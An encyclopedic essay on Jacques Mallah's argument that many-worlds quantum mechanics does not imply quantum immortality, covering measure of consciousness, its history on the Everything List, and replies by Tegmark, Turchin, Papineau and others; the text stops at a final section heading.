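# Jacques Mallah's measure argument against quantum immortality

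## What is quantum immortality, and why did Mallah write against it?

Quantum immortality is the claim that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a person should expect to keep experiencing survival whatever might kill them. On this interpretation, the quantum state never collapses, so every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch. Supporters of quantum immortality reason that some branch always contains a survivor, and that nobody experiences a branch in which they are dead. In *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009), the physicist Jacques Mallah argues that this reasoning confuses the proportion of survivors among those still able to experience anything, which is always 100%, with the total amount of experience, which has decreased.

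### One measurement, two branches

A physicist who measures the spin of a particle along a chosen axis gets one of two results, "up" or "down". If both results are equally likely, the state of the particle before the measurement is

(|up⟩ + |down⟩) / √2

The factor 1/√2 that multiplies each possibility is its amplitude. Squaring it gives 1/2, the squared amplitude.

On the older Copenhagen interpretation the measurement makes this state collapse: one possibility becomes fact and the other vanishes. The physicist Max Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, presents many-worlds as a theory with no collapse and a single postulate, that every isolated system obeys the Schrödinger equation, the law for how quantum states change over time. The universe as a whole is an isolated system, and it includes the person doing the measuring. That person would see "up" if the spin were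 up and "down" if it were down. When the particle's state combines the two, the equation therefore leads to

(|up⟩ |observer who saw up⟩ + |down⟩ |observer who saw down⟩) / √2

Each of these two terms is a branch, which is a part of the quantum state that behaves like a separate world with one definite set of outcomes. Contact with the surroundings stops the terms from interfering in practice, a process called decoherence. Tegmark stresses that there is one quantum state throughout and that nothing splits at some special instant. Decoherence calculations show when treating two parts of the state as separate is a good approximation.

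Each of the two branches has a squared amplitude of 1/2, and these add up to the original 1. Another 50/50 measurement in each branch would produce four branches of 1/4 each. Under the Born rule, the probability of seeing an outcome equals its squared amplitude.

The meaning of "probability" needs explaining when both outcomes are sure to happen. Tegmark uses an example from the physicist Lev Vaidman in which the observer sleeps through the measurement, and the result determines which of two identical rooms her bed ends up in. On waking, each of the two resulting observers knows the whole set-up but not which room she is in, so each can reasonably put her chance of being in the first room at 50%. Ten measurements in a row give 1,024 branches, each with a squared amplitude of 1/1,024. In 672 of them the observer has seen between four and six "up" results, so most observers have records that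 look like tosses of a fair coin.

Counting branches gives the right answer here only because the branches have equal squared amplitudes. If the squared amplitude were 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", there would still be two outcomes, yet experimenters would see "up" about nine times in ten. Many-worlds supporters have long disagreed about what justifies the Born rule on their view. Mallah thinks attempts to derive it from decision theory fail, but he assumes in the 2009 paper that the rule holds.

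### From the device to certain survival

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides whether an observer dies instantly or is unharmed. Suppose an idealised device measures a spin. If the result is "up", nothing happens to the observer, but if it is "down", the observer dies before becoming aware of the result. The idealisation rules out injury and slow death, so the only question left is what the observer should expect. The argument for certain survival is as follows.

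1. Before the measurement there is a living observer, and the spin has a squared amplitude of 1/2 for each result.
2. On the many-worlds interpretation both results occur, each in its own branch.
3. The observer is alive in the "up" branch and dead in the "down" branch.
4. Death ends experience, and here it comes too fast for anyone to notice. Nobody, therefore, has the experience of being in the "down" branch.
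5. The only experience that continues the observer's earlier experience is that of surviving.
6. The observer should therefore expect, with certainty, to survive.

In Tegmark's version, there is "exactly one observer having perceptions both before and after" the event, and she will find herself alive "with 100% certainty". The same holds each time the device runs, so after ten runs there is still a branch in which she has survived all of them.

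A bystander, by contrast, should use the Born rule and expect a 50% chance of seeing the observer die in the first run. After ten runs, the branch with a living observer has a squared amplitude of 1/1,024. The branches in which the bystander has seen the observer die make up the other 99.9% of the total squared amplitude. Tegmark agrees that the bystander sees a death in almost all the terms of the final state.

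A many-worlds supporter can accept the first four steps without accepting the conclusion. The dispute is over whether the observer can ignore the "down" branch because it contains no experience. Mallah argues that the observer cannot, since the measure of consciousness (the amount of conscious experience, analogous to a number of minds) has halved, which for all practical purposes amounts to a 50% chance of death.

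### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of the device tend to conflate three claims that a person can accept or reject separately. The survival claim is that an observer facing the device should expect to survive. The evidence claim is that surviving many runs gives an observer evidence for many-worlds. The immortality claim is that what holds for the device also holds for illness, accidents and old age.

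The claim about evidence depends on a comparison with single-world theories. If only one outcome occurs, the chance of surviving n runs is 0.5ⁿ, or just under 0.1% for ten runs. Tegmark concluded that someone who survived ten runs could rule out collapse with about 99.9% confidence, but could never convince anyone else, because other people would just see a very lucky person. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) divides the claim into two: that an experiment could distinguish many-worlds from its rivals, and that survival would count in favour of many-worlds.

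A recent defence of the idea, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, separates the question of whether to expect to survive from the question of what a survivor can learn from having survived. It calls many-worlds supporters who expect survival "immortalists" and those who do not "mortalists". It counts the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace as mortalists. Papineau also denies that a survivor would have evidence for many-worlds, whereas Carroll and Wallace mainly address whether to expect survival.

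The immortality claim also requires that ordinary dangers resemble the device closely enough. In *Quantum Theory of Immortality*, James Higgo (1998) tried to support this premise with the physics of the brain. Quantum uncertainty in the position of a calcium ion can decide whether a nerve signal passes, the signal can tip a decision, and the decision can determine whether someone survives. Higgo inferred that people will find they have chosen life in every life-or-death decision, but listed this generalisation as the most tentative of the proposal's premises. The philosopher David Lewis also extended the argument to ordinary dangers in a lecture in June 2001. According to Colin Bruce's *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004), Lewis reasoned that every possible cause of death is a variant of the device, because the person always survives in some physically possible history. Lewis found this frightening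 because the person may survive in poor health.

Tegmark's 1997 paper endorses the survival claim and the evidence claim, but Tegmark later rejected the immortality claim in an e-mail, on the ground that most dying is gradual. Mallah rejects both the survival claim and the immortality claim, and allows survival to count as evidence only in the artificial case where just one observer has ever existed.

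### Where the idea came from

Histories of the idea usually start with Hugh Everett, who proposed the many-worlds interpretation in 1957. Mallah writes that Everett believed in quantum immortality "possibly as early as 1957" without publicising it, and cites Shikhovtsev and Ford's *Biographical sketch of Hugh Everett III* (2003). The sketch does say that Everett firmly believed many-worlds guaranteed him immortality, but it relies on one man's memories of 1979 and 1980, which cannot establish what Everett thought in 1957. Peter Byrne, who published a biography of Everett in 2010, reports that Everett discussed quantum suicide in private but thinks it unlikely that he believed in quantum immortality. Everett seems to have known the idea, but he never put it in writing, and it is uncertain whether he accepted it.

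Euan Squires described the thought experiment in print in 1986, in *The Mystery of the Quantum World*. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Squires noted that nobody can observe their own instant death, so survival is the only thing the player can observe and its subjective probability is 1. Alexey Turchin's defence of quantum immortality, *Forever and Again* (2018), lists Squires after the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) and the computer scientist Bruno Marchal (1991), but only because it cites the second edition of Squires's book, from 1994. The 1986 edition supports Mallah's statement that Squires "may have been the first" to publish.

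Tegmark brought the idea to a wide public. His preprint is dated 15 September 1997, and the journal version followed in 1998, so later authors often date the paper to 1998. *The Guardian* ran an article on 15 October 1997. Bruce also mentions coverage in *New Scientist* and *Scientific American*, while Tegmark, in an e-mail that Mallah reproduces, mentions *The Guardian* and *New Scientist*. Tegmark's recollection is the better authority. Tegmark also wrote there that a number of readers had asked him whether many-worlds implied subjective immortality, a conclusion the 1997 paper had not drawn.

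### A critic who accepts the branches

Someone who thinks that measurements have only one outcome can dismiss quantum immortality at once. Mallah cannot dismiss it that way and does not want to, having written on the blog *Ontology & Quantum Mechanics* of tending to support both many-worlds and computationalism, the view that a mind is a kind of computation. In 2007 Mallah also proposed a version of many-worlds, the Many Computations Interpretation, which tries to explain the Born rule by counting the computations that a quantum state carries out. Mallah therefore disagrees with Tegmark and Higgo about quantum immortality while agreeing with them that a surviving branch exists.

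Mallah's argument is more than ten years older than the paper. On 16 November 1998, Higgo posted his proposal to the Everything List, a mailing list devoted largely to the idea that all mathematical structures exist. Mallah objected the same day, in a message preserved as a quotation in Hal Finney's reply, *Re: Quantum Theory of Immortality* (1998). Mallah wrote that although a person survives in some worlds, the total measure of all their copies falls by a factor equal to the apparent chance of survival. Mallah compared this to a case in which fifty out of a hundred copies of someone die, so the person is 50% likely to be among the dead. Finney disagreed because he thought a hundred identical copies share one consciousness, and losing fifty does not change it.

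In *Re: Recent paper on MWI*, a post of 30 April 1999 signed "Many Worlder", Mallah said that he had made this case on the list "numerous times". He was responding to a new paper by the cosmologist Don Page, which followed the usual reasoning that an observer would always find that the device fails. Mallah argued that many-worlds and a single world in an infinite universe give the same predictions about how long people live, because the fraction of observers who reach a given age is the same in both. He sent Page a copy of the post, hoping to persuade him to answer the objection before publishing. In his 2009 paper, Mallah wrote that Page had since recanted.

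A conference led Mallah to turn a mailing-list argument into a paper. From 21 to 24 September 2007, the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Canada, brought together supporters and opponents of many-worlds to mark fifty years since Everett's paper. In *Interlude* (2009), a blog post about the meeting, Mallah recalls hoping to discuss quantum immortality there as something that many-worlds supporters had to stamp out. Most of the talks concerned probability and the Born rule, and the topic received little official mention, although Tegmark was among the speakers. Brief conversations between sessions convinced Mallah that the idea was not being condemned as it deserved, and this "ultimately led" to the paper.

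Mallah posted the paper as a preprint in February 2009, intending it as a "definitive debunking" that others could cite. Mallah wrote it for people who find many-worlds plausible and want to know what follows from it, with no hope of persuading committed believers. Members of the Everything List were discussing it within days. Russell Standish (2009), in the thread *KevinTryon: Jacques Mallah*, judged it neither definitive nor persuasive and complained that the technical passages obscured the issue. Mallah returned to the list to defend the paper and find out what needed clarifying, then revised it in 2011. The front page of *Ontology & Quantum Mechanics* now describes some of the material as "somewhat dated" and links to a newer draft, *Quantum Suicide Could Never be a Beneficial Decision*.

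### The stated motive

For years Mallah criticised quantum immortality only on specialist mailing lists, because he feared that even a refutation would spread the idea. By 2009 popular websites were carrying it, so keeping quiet no longer protected anyone. Mallah described a dilemma for philosophers of physics who favour many-worlds, because anyone they convince may go on to infer that death is impossible. He expected people to die because of that inference unless somebody refuted it forcefully. He also pointed out that the reasoning isn't limited to the reasoner's own life, so a believer could use it to excuse killing others.

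Bruce gives some reason to think a direct refutation was needed. Some of the many-worlds supporters he had heard reject the idea cited the grief their families would feel in the other branches. That is a serious reason, but it doesn't address the inference that survival is certain, and it doesn't apply to someone without dependants.

Not all defenders of quantum immortality regard it as a reason for suicide. Turchin opens *Forever and Again* with a disclaimer that it is not one and urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help. Turchin argues that if quantum immortality is true, the likely result of an attempt is lasting injury and endless suffering, which makes the idea one of the strongest arguments against suicide. Mallah also advises against suicide, but for the opposite reason, that the person will die.

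## Does a person's measure shrink when some of their branches end?

If measure is proportional to squared amplitude, a person's measure shrinks when some of their branches end. Two formulas precisely define Mallah's distinction between the amount of experience and the survivors' share of it.

### An amount and a ratio

In the simplest case, Mallah's measure of consciousness ("measure" for short) is a headcount. If 30 minds see "up" and 10 see "down", the measures are 30 and 10. Mallah allows that some minds may have more consciousness than others, in which case the count needs weights. Effective probability is a ratio of measures:

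effective probability of an outcome = (measure that sees the outcome) / (total measure that sees any outcome)

In the headcount, "up" has an effective probability of 30/40, or 75%. Mallah calls it "effective" because the ratio is used as a probability even though nothing random happens. If none of the 40 people know their result yet, each should be 75% confident in "up", because that matches how common "up" is among them.

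To apply this to many-worlds, Mallah restates the Born rule in terms of measure. For a single observer:

measure of seeing an outcome = k × (sum of the squared amplitudes of the branches in which the observer sees it)

Here k is a constant that can be set to 1. If several people in a branch see the outcome, the branch's squared amplitude counts once for each of them. The number of finer sub-branches makes no difference.

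### Ten rounds of the device

Suppose an observer starts with measure 1 and goes through ten rounds, each with a 50% chance of survival. The observer's measure is proportional to the squared amplitude of the surviving branch, so each round halves it. After n rounds it is (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/1024 after all ten.

By contrast, the effective probability of being alive after the tenth round is 1. Only survivors observe anything at that point, so the numerator and denominator are both 1/1,024. The table compares the device with a harmless version that only displays the result.

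| Rounds completed | Observer's total measure, harmless version | Observer's total measure, fatal version | Effective probability of being alive, among those observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 |

Mallah accepts the last column, which is the source of Tegmark's "100% certainty", but that column would look the same after any disaster with survivors. If one person in a thousand survives a shipwreck, 100% of the people who can still observe anything are alive, but that doesn't mean the shipwreck was safe.

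### Why the two are easy to confuse

In the harmless version the total measure is always 1, so dividing by it leaves measure and effective probability equal, and a physicist can use either. Mallah thinks the mistake comes from the habit of using them interchangeably. A person who ages in complete safety will branch into a large number N of versions with different lives. Each has on average 1/N of the original measure, and together they have all of it.

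Measure and effective probability no longer match after an observer dies. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, gives an example with three equal branches, each containing one observer (A, B and C). Each observer has a measure of 1/3 and an effective probability of 1/3. When C dies, the total measure drops to 2/3, so A's effective probability rises to 1/2, although nothing has happened to A and A's measure is still 1/3. Mallah concludes that measure is the quantity that matters and that probability is "a mere derived quantity".

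### Three supporting cases

Mallah's first case is set in a classical universe so large that it contains many planets almost exactly like Earth. Some of the people on them are copies of one another, with the same memories but different locations. Every copy of a certain person faces a non-quantum version of the device, and small physical differences between the devices cause half of the copies to die. The survivors on other planets do not make this safe for anyone taking part.

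A defender of quantum immortality may answer that the people on the planets were always separate individuals, whereas in many-worlds a single person branches. Mallah replies that physical separateness cannot matter that much to someone who thinks minds are physical. The atoms in a body change over the years, and on this view a person who vanished from one place while an exact copy appeared in another would have nothing to fear. This example may seem to help the defender by treating a copy as good enough, but it is harmless because a new copy replaces the old one, whereas the device replaces no one and the population falls by half.

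Next, Mallah changes how quickly the victims die. If they take several minutes, there are both unharmed and dying copies during that time, and taking part was obviously a bad idea. Once the dying copies are dead, the survivors have gained nothing from them, because consciousness does not jump from one body to another. If death is instant instead, the survivors are physically identical to those in the slow version, so the final situation is no better.

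This case is less decisive than the planets case. Tegmark requires a sudden death because a slow one leaves someone aware that they are doomed, and a defender can say that this awareness is the only bad thing about a slow death. Mallah shows that the same amount of experience remains at the end either way, but whether the observer should mind the loss is a question about values.

The remaining case concerns Tegmark's phrase "exactly one observer". Mallah objects that many-worlds gives no sense in which there is exactly one observer, before or after the measurement. The notation encourages the mistake. The starting state can be written with the observer outside the brackets:

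(|up⟩ + |down⟩) |observer⟩ / √2

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same state in a form that seems to contain two observers:

(|up⟩ |observer⟩ + |down⟩ |observer⟩) / √2

Counting the symbols therefore doesn't settle whether a person's measure shrinks. Suppose the "up" branch alone contains as many observers as there were at the start. In a harmless spin measurement, the "down" branch also contains living observers, and by the same reasoning it contains just as many, so the measurement would double the number of people. Mallah points out that measuring spins would then create human life just as having babies does, and that failing to measure them would be a grave moral wrong.

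### The constant-measure assumption

A defender can avoid the doubling by letting the measure of the "up" branch depend on what happens in the "down" branch. It would be 1/2 if the other observer lives and 1 if the other observer dies. This is the constant-measure assumption, that a person's total measure stays the same as long as at least one branch contains them:

Σᵢ mᵢₚ = Mₚ = constant

Here mᵢₚ is the measure of person p in branch i, and Mₚ is the person's total measure. The equation is Mallah's reconstruction of the view of Paul Tappenden, who did not state it in this form. Tappenden had argued against Papineau that a person's expectations need not follow squared amplitude when death is a possible outcome. For the ten rounds, the equation makes the survivor's measure 1,024 times what the squared amplitude gives.

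Mallah's main objection is that nothing could cause the surviving branch's measure to increase. He relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a physical system does. Whether a device kills the observer on "down" or switches on a lamp instead, the "up" branch is physically identical and has the same amplitude. If experience depends on the physical state of the branch, the "up" branch must contain the same amount of experience in both cases. That amount is 1/2 with the lamp, so it is also 1/2 with the fatal device.

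This reasoning holds for branches, but not for every way of dividing up a quantum state. Mallah showed this in 2007 with two states, (|dead⟩ + |alive⟩)/√2 and (|dead⟩ − |alive⟩)/√2. Each has a living part, but adding the states cancels the living parts and leaves only |dead⟩. So one part of a quantum state can eliminate experience in another part when the two interfere. Mallah's objection depends on decoherence, which in practice prevents this between branches.

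Mallah also argues that the equation is poorly defined, because it requires a fact about who counts as person p. In many-worlds, there is no sharp line between a diverged version of someone and a stranger who happens to be similar. Suppose one copy of Bob lived in the distant past, and evolution later produces a million Bobs on a million planets. If Bob's total has to stay constant, each later Bob has a millionth of a person's measure. Without the early Bob, each would presumably have had an ordinary amount, and it is hard to see why one Bob who died long ago should make such a difference.

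Not every defender needs the equation. Papineau accuses them of "premature renormalisation", meaning that they apply the survivor's certainty after the experiment to the person beforehand. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that expecting survival doesn't change the Born rule. The observer is asking what they should expect to experience given that some successors will exist, and branches without successors are irrelevant to that conditional question. A defender who takes this line can accept that the observer's measure falls to 1/1,024 but deny that the fall should affect the observer's choice.

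### Why measure should follow squared amplitude

The 2009 paper assumes the Born rule, but Mallah's Many Computations Interpretation offers a reason for it. If a mind is a computation, and a physical system can carry out the same computation many times, then the number of minds is the number of times the system carries it out. If that number turned out to be proportional to squared amplitude, the Born rule would follow from counting minds, and one round of the device would halve the number of minds.

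In *Is the Born Rule Anthropically Determined?*, Weissman (2014) briefly describes how the counting might work. Mallah supposes that the quantum state has a signal-like part and a background of random noise. A computation is reliable only if its signal stands out from the noise, and averaging over a larger region makes the signal clearer. The region's required size is inversely proportional to the square of the signal's strength. A signal three times as strong needs a region one-ninth the size, so nine times as many separate computations fit into the same space.

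As Weissman noted, there is no independent reason to believe in the noise, and this is the derivation's weak point. Weissman suggested that only a state with such noise would produce probabilities regular enough for anyone to reason about, but could not name a new prediction that would test the idea. Mallah acknowledged in 2007 that if computationalism and the quantum state give the wrong probabilities, either physics or the philosophy of mind will have to change. The derivation is therefore a proposal, and the argument against quantum immortality has to rest on the Born rule itself.

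Under a rival rule, the observer's measure would not shrink over the ten rounds. This rule gives every observation that exists the same measure, whatever its amplitude. One kind of surviving observation exists after each round, so its measure is 1 every time. Mallah discusses a version of the rule by Patrick Van Esch because existing derivations of the Born rule fail to exclude it.

Like branch counting, the rule makes wrong predictions for laboratory experiments when the squared amplitudes are unequal. Someone who relies on the Born rule for ordinary measurements needs a reason to drop it for fatal ones.

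In the 2009 thread that Standish started, Brent Meeker took a position close to the rival rule. He suggested that a computation either exists or doesn't, so neither a second copy nor a smaller amplitude changes anything. He also observed that people notice no dimming of consciousness as the branches multiply. Mallah asked how Meeker would then explain the Born rule. Mallah had already told another member that measure affects how common an observation is, "not what it feels like". A survivor of ten rounds would feel as alive as before, so introspection cannot show whether their measure has shrunk.

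### Does quantum mechanics fix the amplitude afterwards?

Standish's objection is more technical. In a follow-up message, he wrote out the Born rule in its textbook form, which is equivalent to:

probability of a result = ⟨ψ|P|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩

Here ψ is the state before the measurement, and P picks out the part of it that corresponds to the result. Standish pointed out that this is a conditional probability, the chance of a result given the earlier state. It does not fix the size of the state afterwards, which physicists usually rescale to 1 for convenience. So Mallah must be assuming something more when he treats the squared amplitude of a branch as an amount that carries over from one round to the next.

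Mallah had answered Standish's first version of this point that rescaling "only makes sense in a collapse interpretation", except as a convenience. Collapse removes the other possibilities, so there is nothing left to compare the survivor with, but in many-worlds they still exist. The Schrödinger equation keeps the total squared amplitude constant and leaves the "up" branch with half of it, whether or not the observer in the "down" branch is alive.

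A reply to Standish on the list fairly pointed out that many-worlds supporters have to explain why an experimenter who treats the state as collapsed after one measurement will correctly predict the next. Part of the explanation is that a second 50/50 measurement splits a branch of measure 1/2 into two branches of measure 1/4, each half of the original. Rescaling the original branch to 1 doesn't change those proportions, so it doesn't affect predictions of the next result. The success of those predictions is therefore no evidence that the amount of experience has been restored.

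Mallah is right about the amplitudes, but as Standish correctly notes, the textbook rule does not equate squared amplitude with an amount of consciousness. The revised paper makes that additional assumption explicit by stating the Born rule separately in terms of measure. A reader who rejects the assumption has no reason to accept the figure of 1/1,024.

### Can forgetting restore measure?

Turchin accepts that a person's measure declines as branches end, but argues that forgetting can make up for the loss by merging minds. Suppose two people, both called Alice, have identical memories except that one remembers a green first cup and the other a yellow one. If both forget the colour, their minds become the same, and Turchin counts them as one person with double the measure. If one of them then died, the measure would only fall back to its original level.

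By this reckoning, each forgotten bit of information doubles a person's measure. Forgetting a kilobit would multiply it by roughly 10³⁰⁰, enough to offset about 1,000 rounds of the device. Turchin adds that minds become simpler as death approaches, so a dying person would merge with more and more others.

Turchin himself has doubts about this reasoning because, if it were sound, people could gain a larger share of the universe by deliberately losing their memories, which he calls "obviously absurd". He takes this partly as a warning to anyone who wants to refute quantum immortality by multiplying the value of an outcome by its measure. He also thinks merging seems to work only for unconnected copies in a very large universe, and is unsure whether it works in many-worlds.

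The larger problem is that merging adds no experience. If each Alice has a measure of 1, the total is 2 both before and after they forget, even though forgetting leaves one kind of Alice instead of two. When one dies, the total drops to 1, just as it would have if both had remembered their cups. Forgetting changes how the experiences are grouped, but the death still removes half of them.

The same holds in many-worlds if measure follows squared amplitude. Mallah's formula adds up all the branches in which an observer has a given experience, so two branches that come to contain the same experience are counted together, but neither gets larger. Turchin could reply that a person is a pattern of information, so everyone with that pattern counts towards the person's measure. In that case, "a person's measure" can rise without any additional experience, just because the description of the person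 has become less detailed. The total amount of experience does not depend on the description, and it falls when someone dies.

Turchin raises a related worry in a later post, *If I care about measure, choices have additional burden*. If every quantum event splits the world, a person's measure should shrink by 20 orders of magnitude every second, and a semi-random choice between jobs or countries might cut it by another factor of ten, though nobody notices or minds. But these figures cover only one version of the person. Ten equally weighted careers produce ten versions, each with a tenth of the measure, so the total is still 1, whereas ten rounds of the device leave a total of 1/1,024.

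## Is it rational to care only about the branches in which one survives?

Someone can accept that the device halves their measure and still ask why that should matter to them. Mallah answers that they should choose the future they want most, rather than treat the choice as a gamble on which branch they will end up in. In many-worlds, a person who knows how the device works has nothing to be uncertain about beforehand, because both outcomes will happen. In his view, they will end up in all of the branches or, if a person is only a single moment of experience, in none.

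### A total and an average

Mallah expects most many-worlds supporters to want "the most good for the most people", and expresses this preference as

U = Σᵢ Σₚ mᵢₚ qᵢₚ

As before, mᵢₚ is the measure of person p in branch i, but it now depends on the choice. The new term, qᵢₚ, is the value the chooser places on each unit of that person's experience, a kind of quality-of-life score. The sum covers every person and animal in every branch. If the choice affects how long people live, the sum must also run over time.

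Suppose an observer with a measure of 1 scores ordinary life at 10 and life with a prize at 12. The observer bets on a 50/50 spin measurement and wins the prize in the "up" branch. In the "down" branch, the observer goes home without the prize in the harmless version of the bet and dies in the fatal version. The table leaves out other people and compares Mallah's total with the average over survivors, which is the total divided by the remaining measure.

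| Choice | Mallah's total | Average over survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bet | 1 × 10 = 10 | 10 |
| Harmless version | ½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = 11 | 11 |
| Fatal version | ½ × 12 = 6 | 12 |

One rule averages value over the branches in which a person survives, and the other, Mallah's, totals value weighted by measure. They rank bets the same way unless someone could die, so ordinary bets cannot show which rule a person follows. The average ranks the fatal version of the bet above the harmless one, 12 to 11, only because it leaves out the losing half; the winner's prize is the same in both. Mallah's total is 5 points lower for the fatal version, whatever the size of the prize, because the lost half-measure of ordinary life was worth 5. Counting other people makes the fatal version worse still, since the "down" branch also contains the bereaved.

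### What believers want

Mallah concedes that no utility function is correct or incorrect, because "it all depends on the decider's emotional desires". He therefore cannot call someone irrational for caring only about the average. Instead, he claims that believers in quantum immortality do not have that preference. He asks them, for example, whether they would rather die or extend their lives by reliving exactly the same moments. Reliving them adds measure but nothing new, so anyone who chooses it seems to want measure for its own sake. Mallah reports that in every such discussion, "and there were many", he concluded that the believer wanted more measure and did not expect the device to reduce it.

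This is weak evidence, because Mallah gives no count or record of the conversations and was arguing with the people whose values he was interpreting. The question also offers death as the only alternative, so someone might choose repetition out of fear of death without caring how many copies of them exist at once. The evidence does show that some believers may be mistaken about what their own values imply, and the measure argument could change their minds.

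In *Ontology & Quantum Mechanics*, Mallah lists a later draft called *Quantum Suicide Could Never be a Beneficial Decision*. The title makes a stronger claim than the 2009 argument can support. If no utility function is incorrect, the claim can be true only for people who value measure.

### Why the Deutsch–Wallace proof does not help

Some many-worlds supporters think rationality settles how to weigh branches. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must weigh outcomes by squared amplitude, and Wallace developed it. If the proof worked and covered death, it would rule out caring only about the branches in which one survives.

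Mallah cannot use Wallace's decision-theoretic argument, because he had already argued that it fails. In 2011 he revised his 2008 paper, *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, to cover Wallace's newer version, which relies on an axiom called diachronic consistency. Roughly, if a person's future self in every branch would prefer one follow-up action to another, the person must prefer it now. Mallah objects that this ignores changes in the number of future selves. In his example, Bob can inherit $1 million, or split into two identical copies who inherit $500,000 each. Any one Bob would rather have the million. Mallah reads the axiom as requiring Bob to refuse the split, yet Bob could reasonably prefer two good lives to one richer life.

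According to Mallah, the axiom makes sense only if the total amount of consciousness never changes. Squared amplitude is one of the few quantities that quantum mechanics conserves, so making that assumption comes close to assuming the Born rule, which would make the proof circular. The example also shows how much people must accept to adopt Mallah's own rule. He says most people "should" prefer the split unless they see no value in more human life, but plenty of people who value their lives don't want to be duplicated.

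The wider dispute over the probabilities is still open. In *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, Steeger and Read (2026) describe many-worlds supporters as agreeing that principles about uncertain belief should yield the probabilities but disagreeing about how, while critics call every such attempt circular. They propose to resolve the dispute by starting from the conditions under which branches are isolated from each other. Even a successful derivation might not settle the question about death, as Mark William O'Brien points out in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which the philosophy journal *Synthese* has accepted. The Deutsch–Wallace proof derives rational preferences among a given set of possible rewards. It therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question, which is whether that set includes a branch without the chooser when only the chooser's own experience is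 at stake.

### When each copy controls only its own future

Ordinary reasoning about risk applies if each copy of a person can affect only one future copy. In Mallah's example of many planets, an observer's decision determines who lives on their own planet and has no effect on the copies elsewhere. The observer doesn't know whether the local device will kill them, so they are truly uncertain, with a 50% chance of death. Someone who values the life they can affect has the usual reason to refuse the risk.

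Mallah calls this causal differentiation. He thinks it could also occur in many-worlds, either in versions that add hidden variables (facts beyond the quantum state) or in his own Many Computations Interpretation, where minds in the same large-scale branch might have different fates. In the standard picture, though, one person before the measurement leads to the people in both branches, so this reasoning doesn't apply.

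David Lewis's account of personal identity would restore the uncertainty without new physics. It holds that two people exist from the start and are indistinguishable until the measurement separates them. O'Brien objects that this requires a hidden fact about who each person is, which no observation could reveal and which many supporters of a minimal many-worlds theory reject. Mallah avoids that difficulty because he needs only a causal link between a decision and a future life. He says there is no fundamental difference between affecting one's own future copy and affecting any other future person.

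### The dispute over Schrödinger's cat

The published debate over whether to ignore the branches in which one dies began in 2000, when the philosopher Peter J. Lewis (not David Lewis) argued that the many-minds interpretation, a relative of many-worlds, has absurd implications for how to act. On this interpretation, an observer evolves into successors who each see one outcome. Lewis imagined an invitation to join Schrödinger's cat in its box, with a 50% chance of dying. Refusing carries a significant risk of an unpleasant but survivable punishment. Someone who accepts has only one successor, who is unharmed, so the interpretation seems to imply that one should accept.

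In *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003), Papineau replied that the conclusion depends on an unstated choice between two premises. Under the first, people should weigh the good and bad results for their successors. Under the second, they should weigh good and bad outcomes whether or not a successor is there to experience them. With the second premise, the theory implies that the person should refuse, as ordinary thinking does.

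Papineau considered and rejected three reasons to prefer the first premise. The first reason is that only experiences have value. He objected that a person can care about a secret garden flourishing after their death even if nobody will ever enjoy it. He also argued that if an outcome is valuable because it contains one's future experiences, an outcome without them is worth less, and expected utility requires only that comparison. If outcomes without experience did not count, people who believe in a single world could ignore the risk of death too.

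The second possible reason is that the survivor will later be certain of having survived. Papineau dismissed this as premature renormalisation, arguing that a choice should depend on the probabilities at the time of choosing, when survival still has a probability of 50%. O'Brien answers that this assumes what is in dispute, because both outcomes are certain to happen and physics supplies only their squared amplitudes. The question is how a person should turn those amplitudes into expectations.

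The third reason would work if it were true. Some versions of many-minds hold that a branch exists only because a mind experiences it, so there would be no branch in which the person is dead. Papineau accepted that such a theory would remove the reason to refuse, but observed that Peter Lewis had not relied on it. Lewis meant his argument to cover many-worlds as well, where branches do not need minds to exist.

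David Lewis reached a conclusion similar to Peter Lewis's in a 2001 lecture, published in 2004 after his death. He held that the rule connecting expectations to squared amplitudes, which he called "intensities", is about what a person will experience, and dead people experience nothing. A person therefore excludes branches without experience before dividing their expectations among the rest. David Lewis did not think this showed that many-worlds was false, but by Papineau's account, he thought it gave people a reason to wish it were. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, defended the many-worlds account of probability against him and argued that it explains probability better than the orthodox view does. O'Brien reports that Papineau also accused him of altering the intensity rule without a good reason.

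### Did Mallah read Tappenden fairly?

Tappenden's reply to Papineau also appeared in 2004. In the passage Mallah quotes, Tappenden says there is good reason to think that "personal expectational weights part company with branch measures" (squared amplitudes) when death is possible. He adds that the value people place on outcomes must follow squared amplitudes in ordinary cases, but that this gives no reason to think it must do so when someone might die.

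Mallah reads this as the constant-measure assumption, though he acknowledges that this is his own interpretation of what Tappenden "must have been thinking". The quoted words do not require that reading. Tappenden is discussing expectations and values, and he could consistently agree that the surviving branch contains half the original consciousness while denying that the halving has to guide the person's choice. The constant-measure assumption is a physical claim that would justify Tappenden's conclusion if it were true, but refuting it does not refute Tappenden if he never made it.

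Mallah's other objection to Tappenden stays closer to what Tappenden wrote. He says that expectational weights are irrelevant because a person who knows the whole set-up is not uncertain about anything. This counts against the idea that the observer is waiting to discover which branch they will be in. But Tappenden can still say that the weights describe how much the observer cares about each branch, which is how Mallah uses measure in his own formula.

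### Two questions about the future

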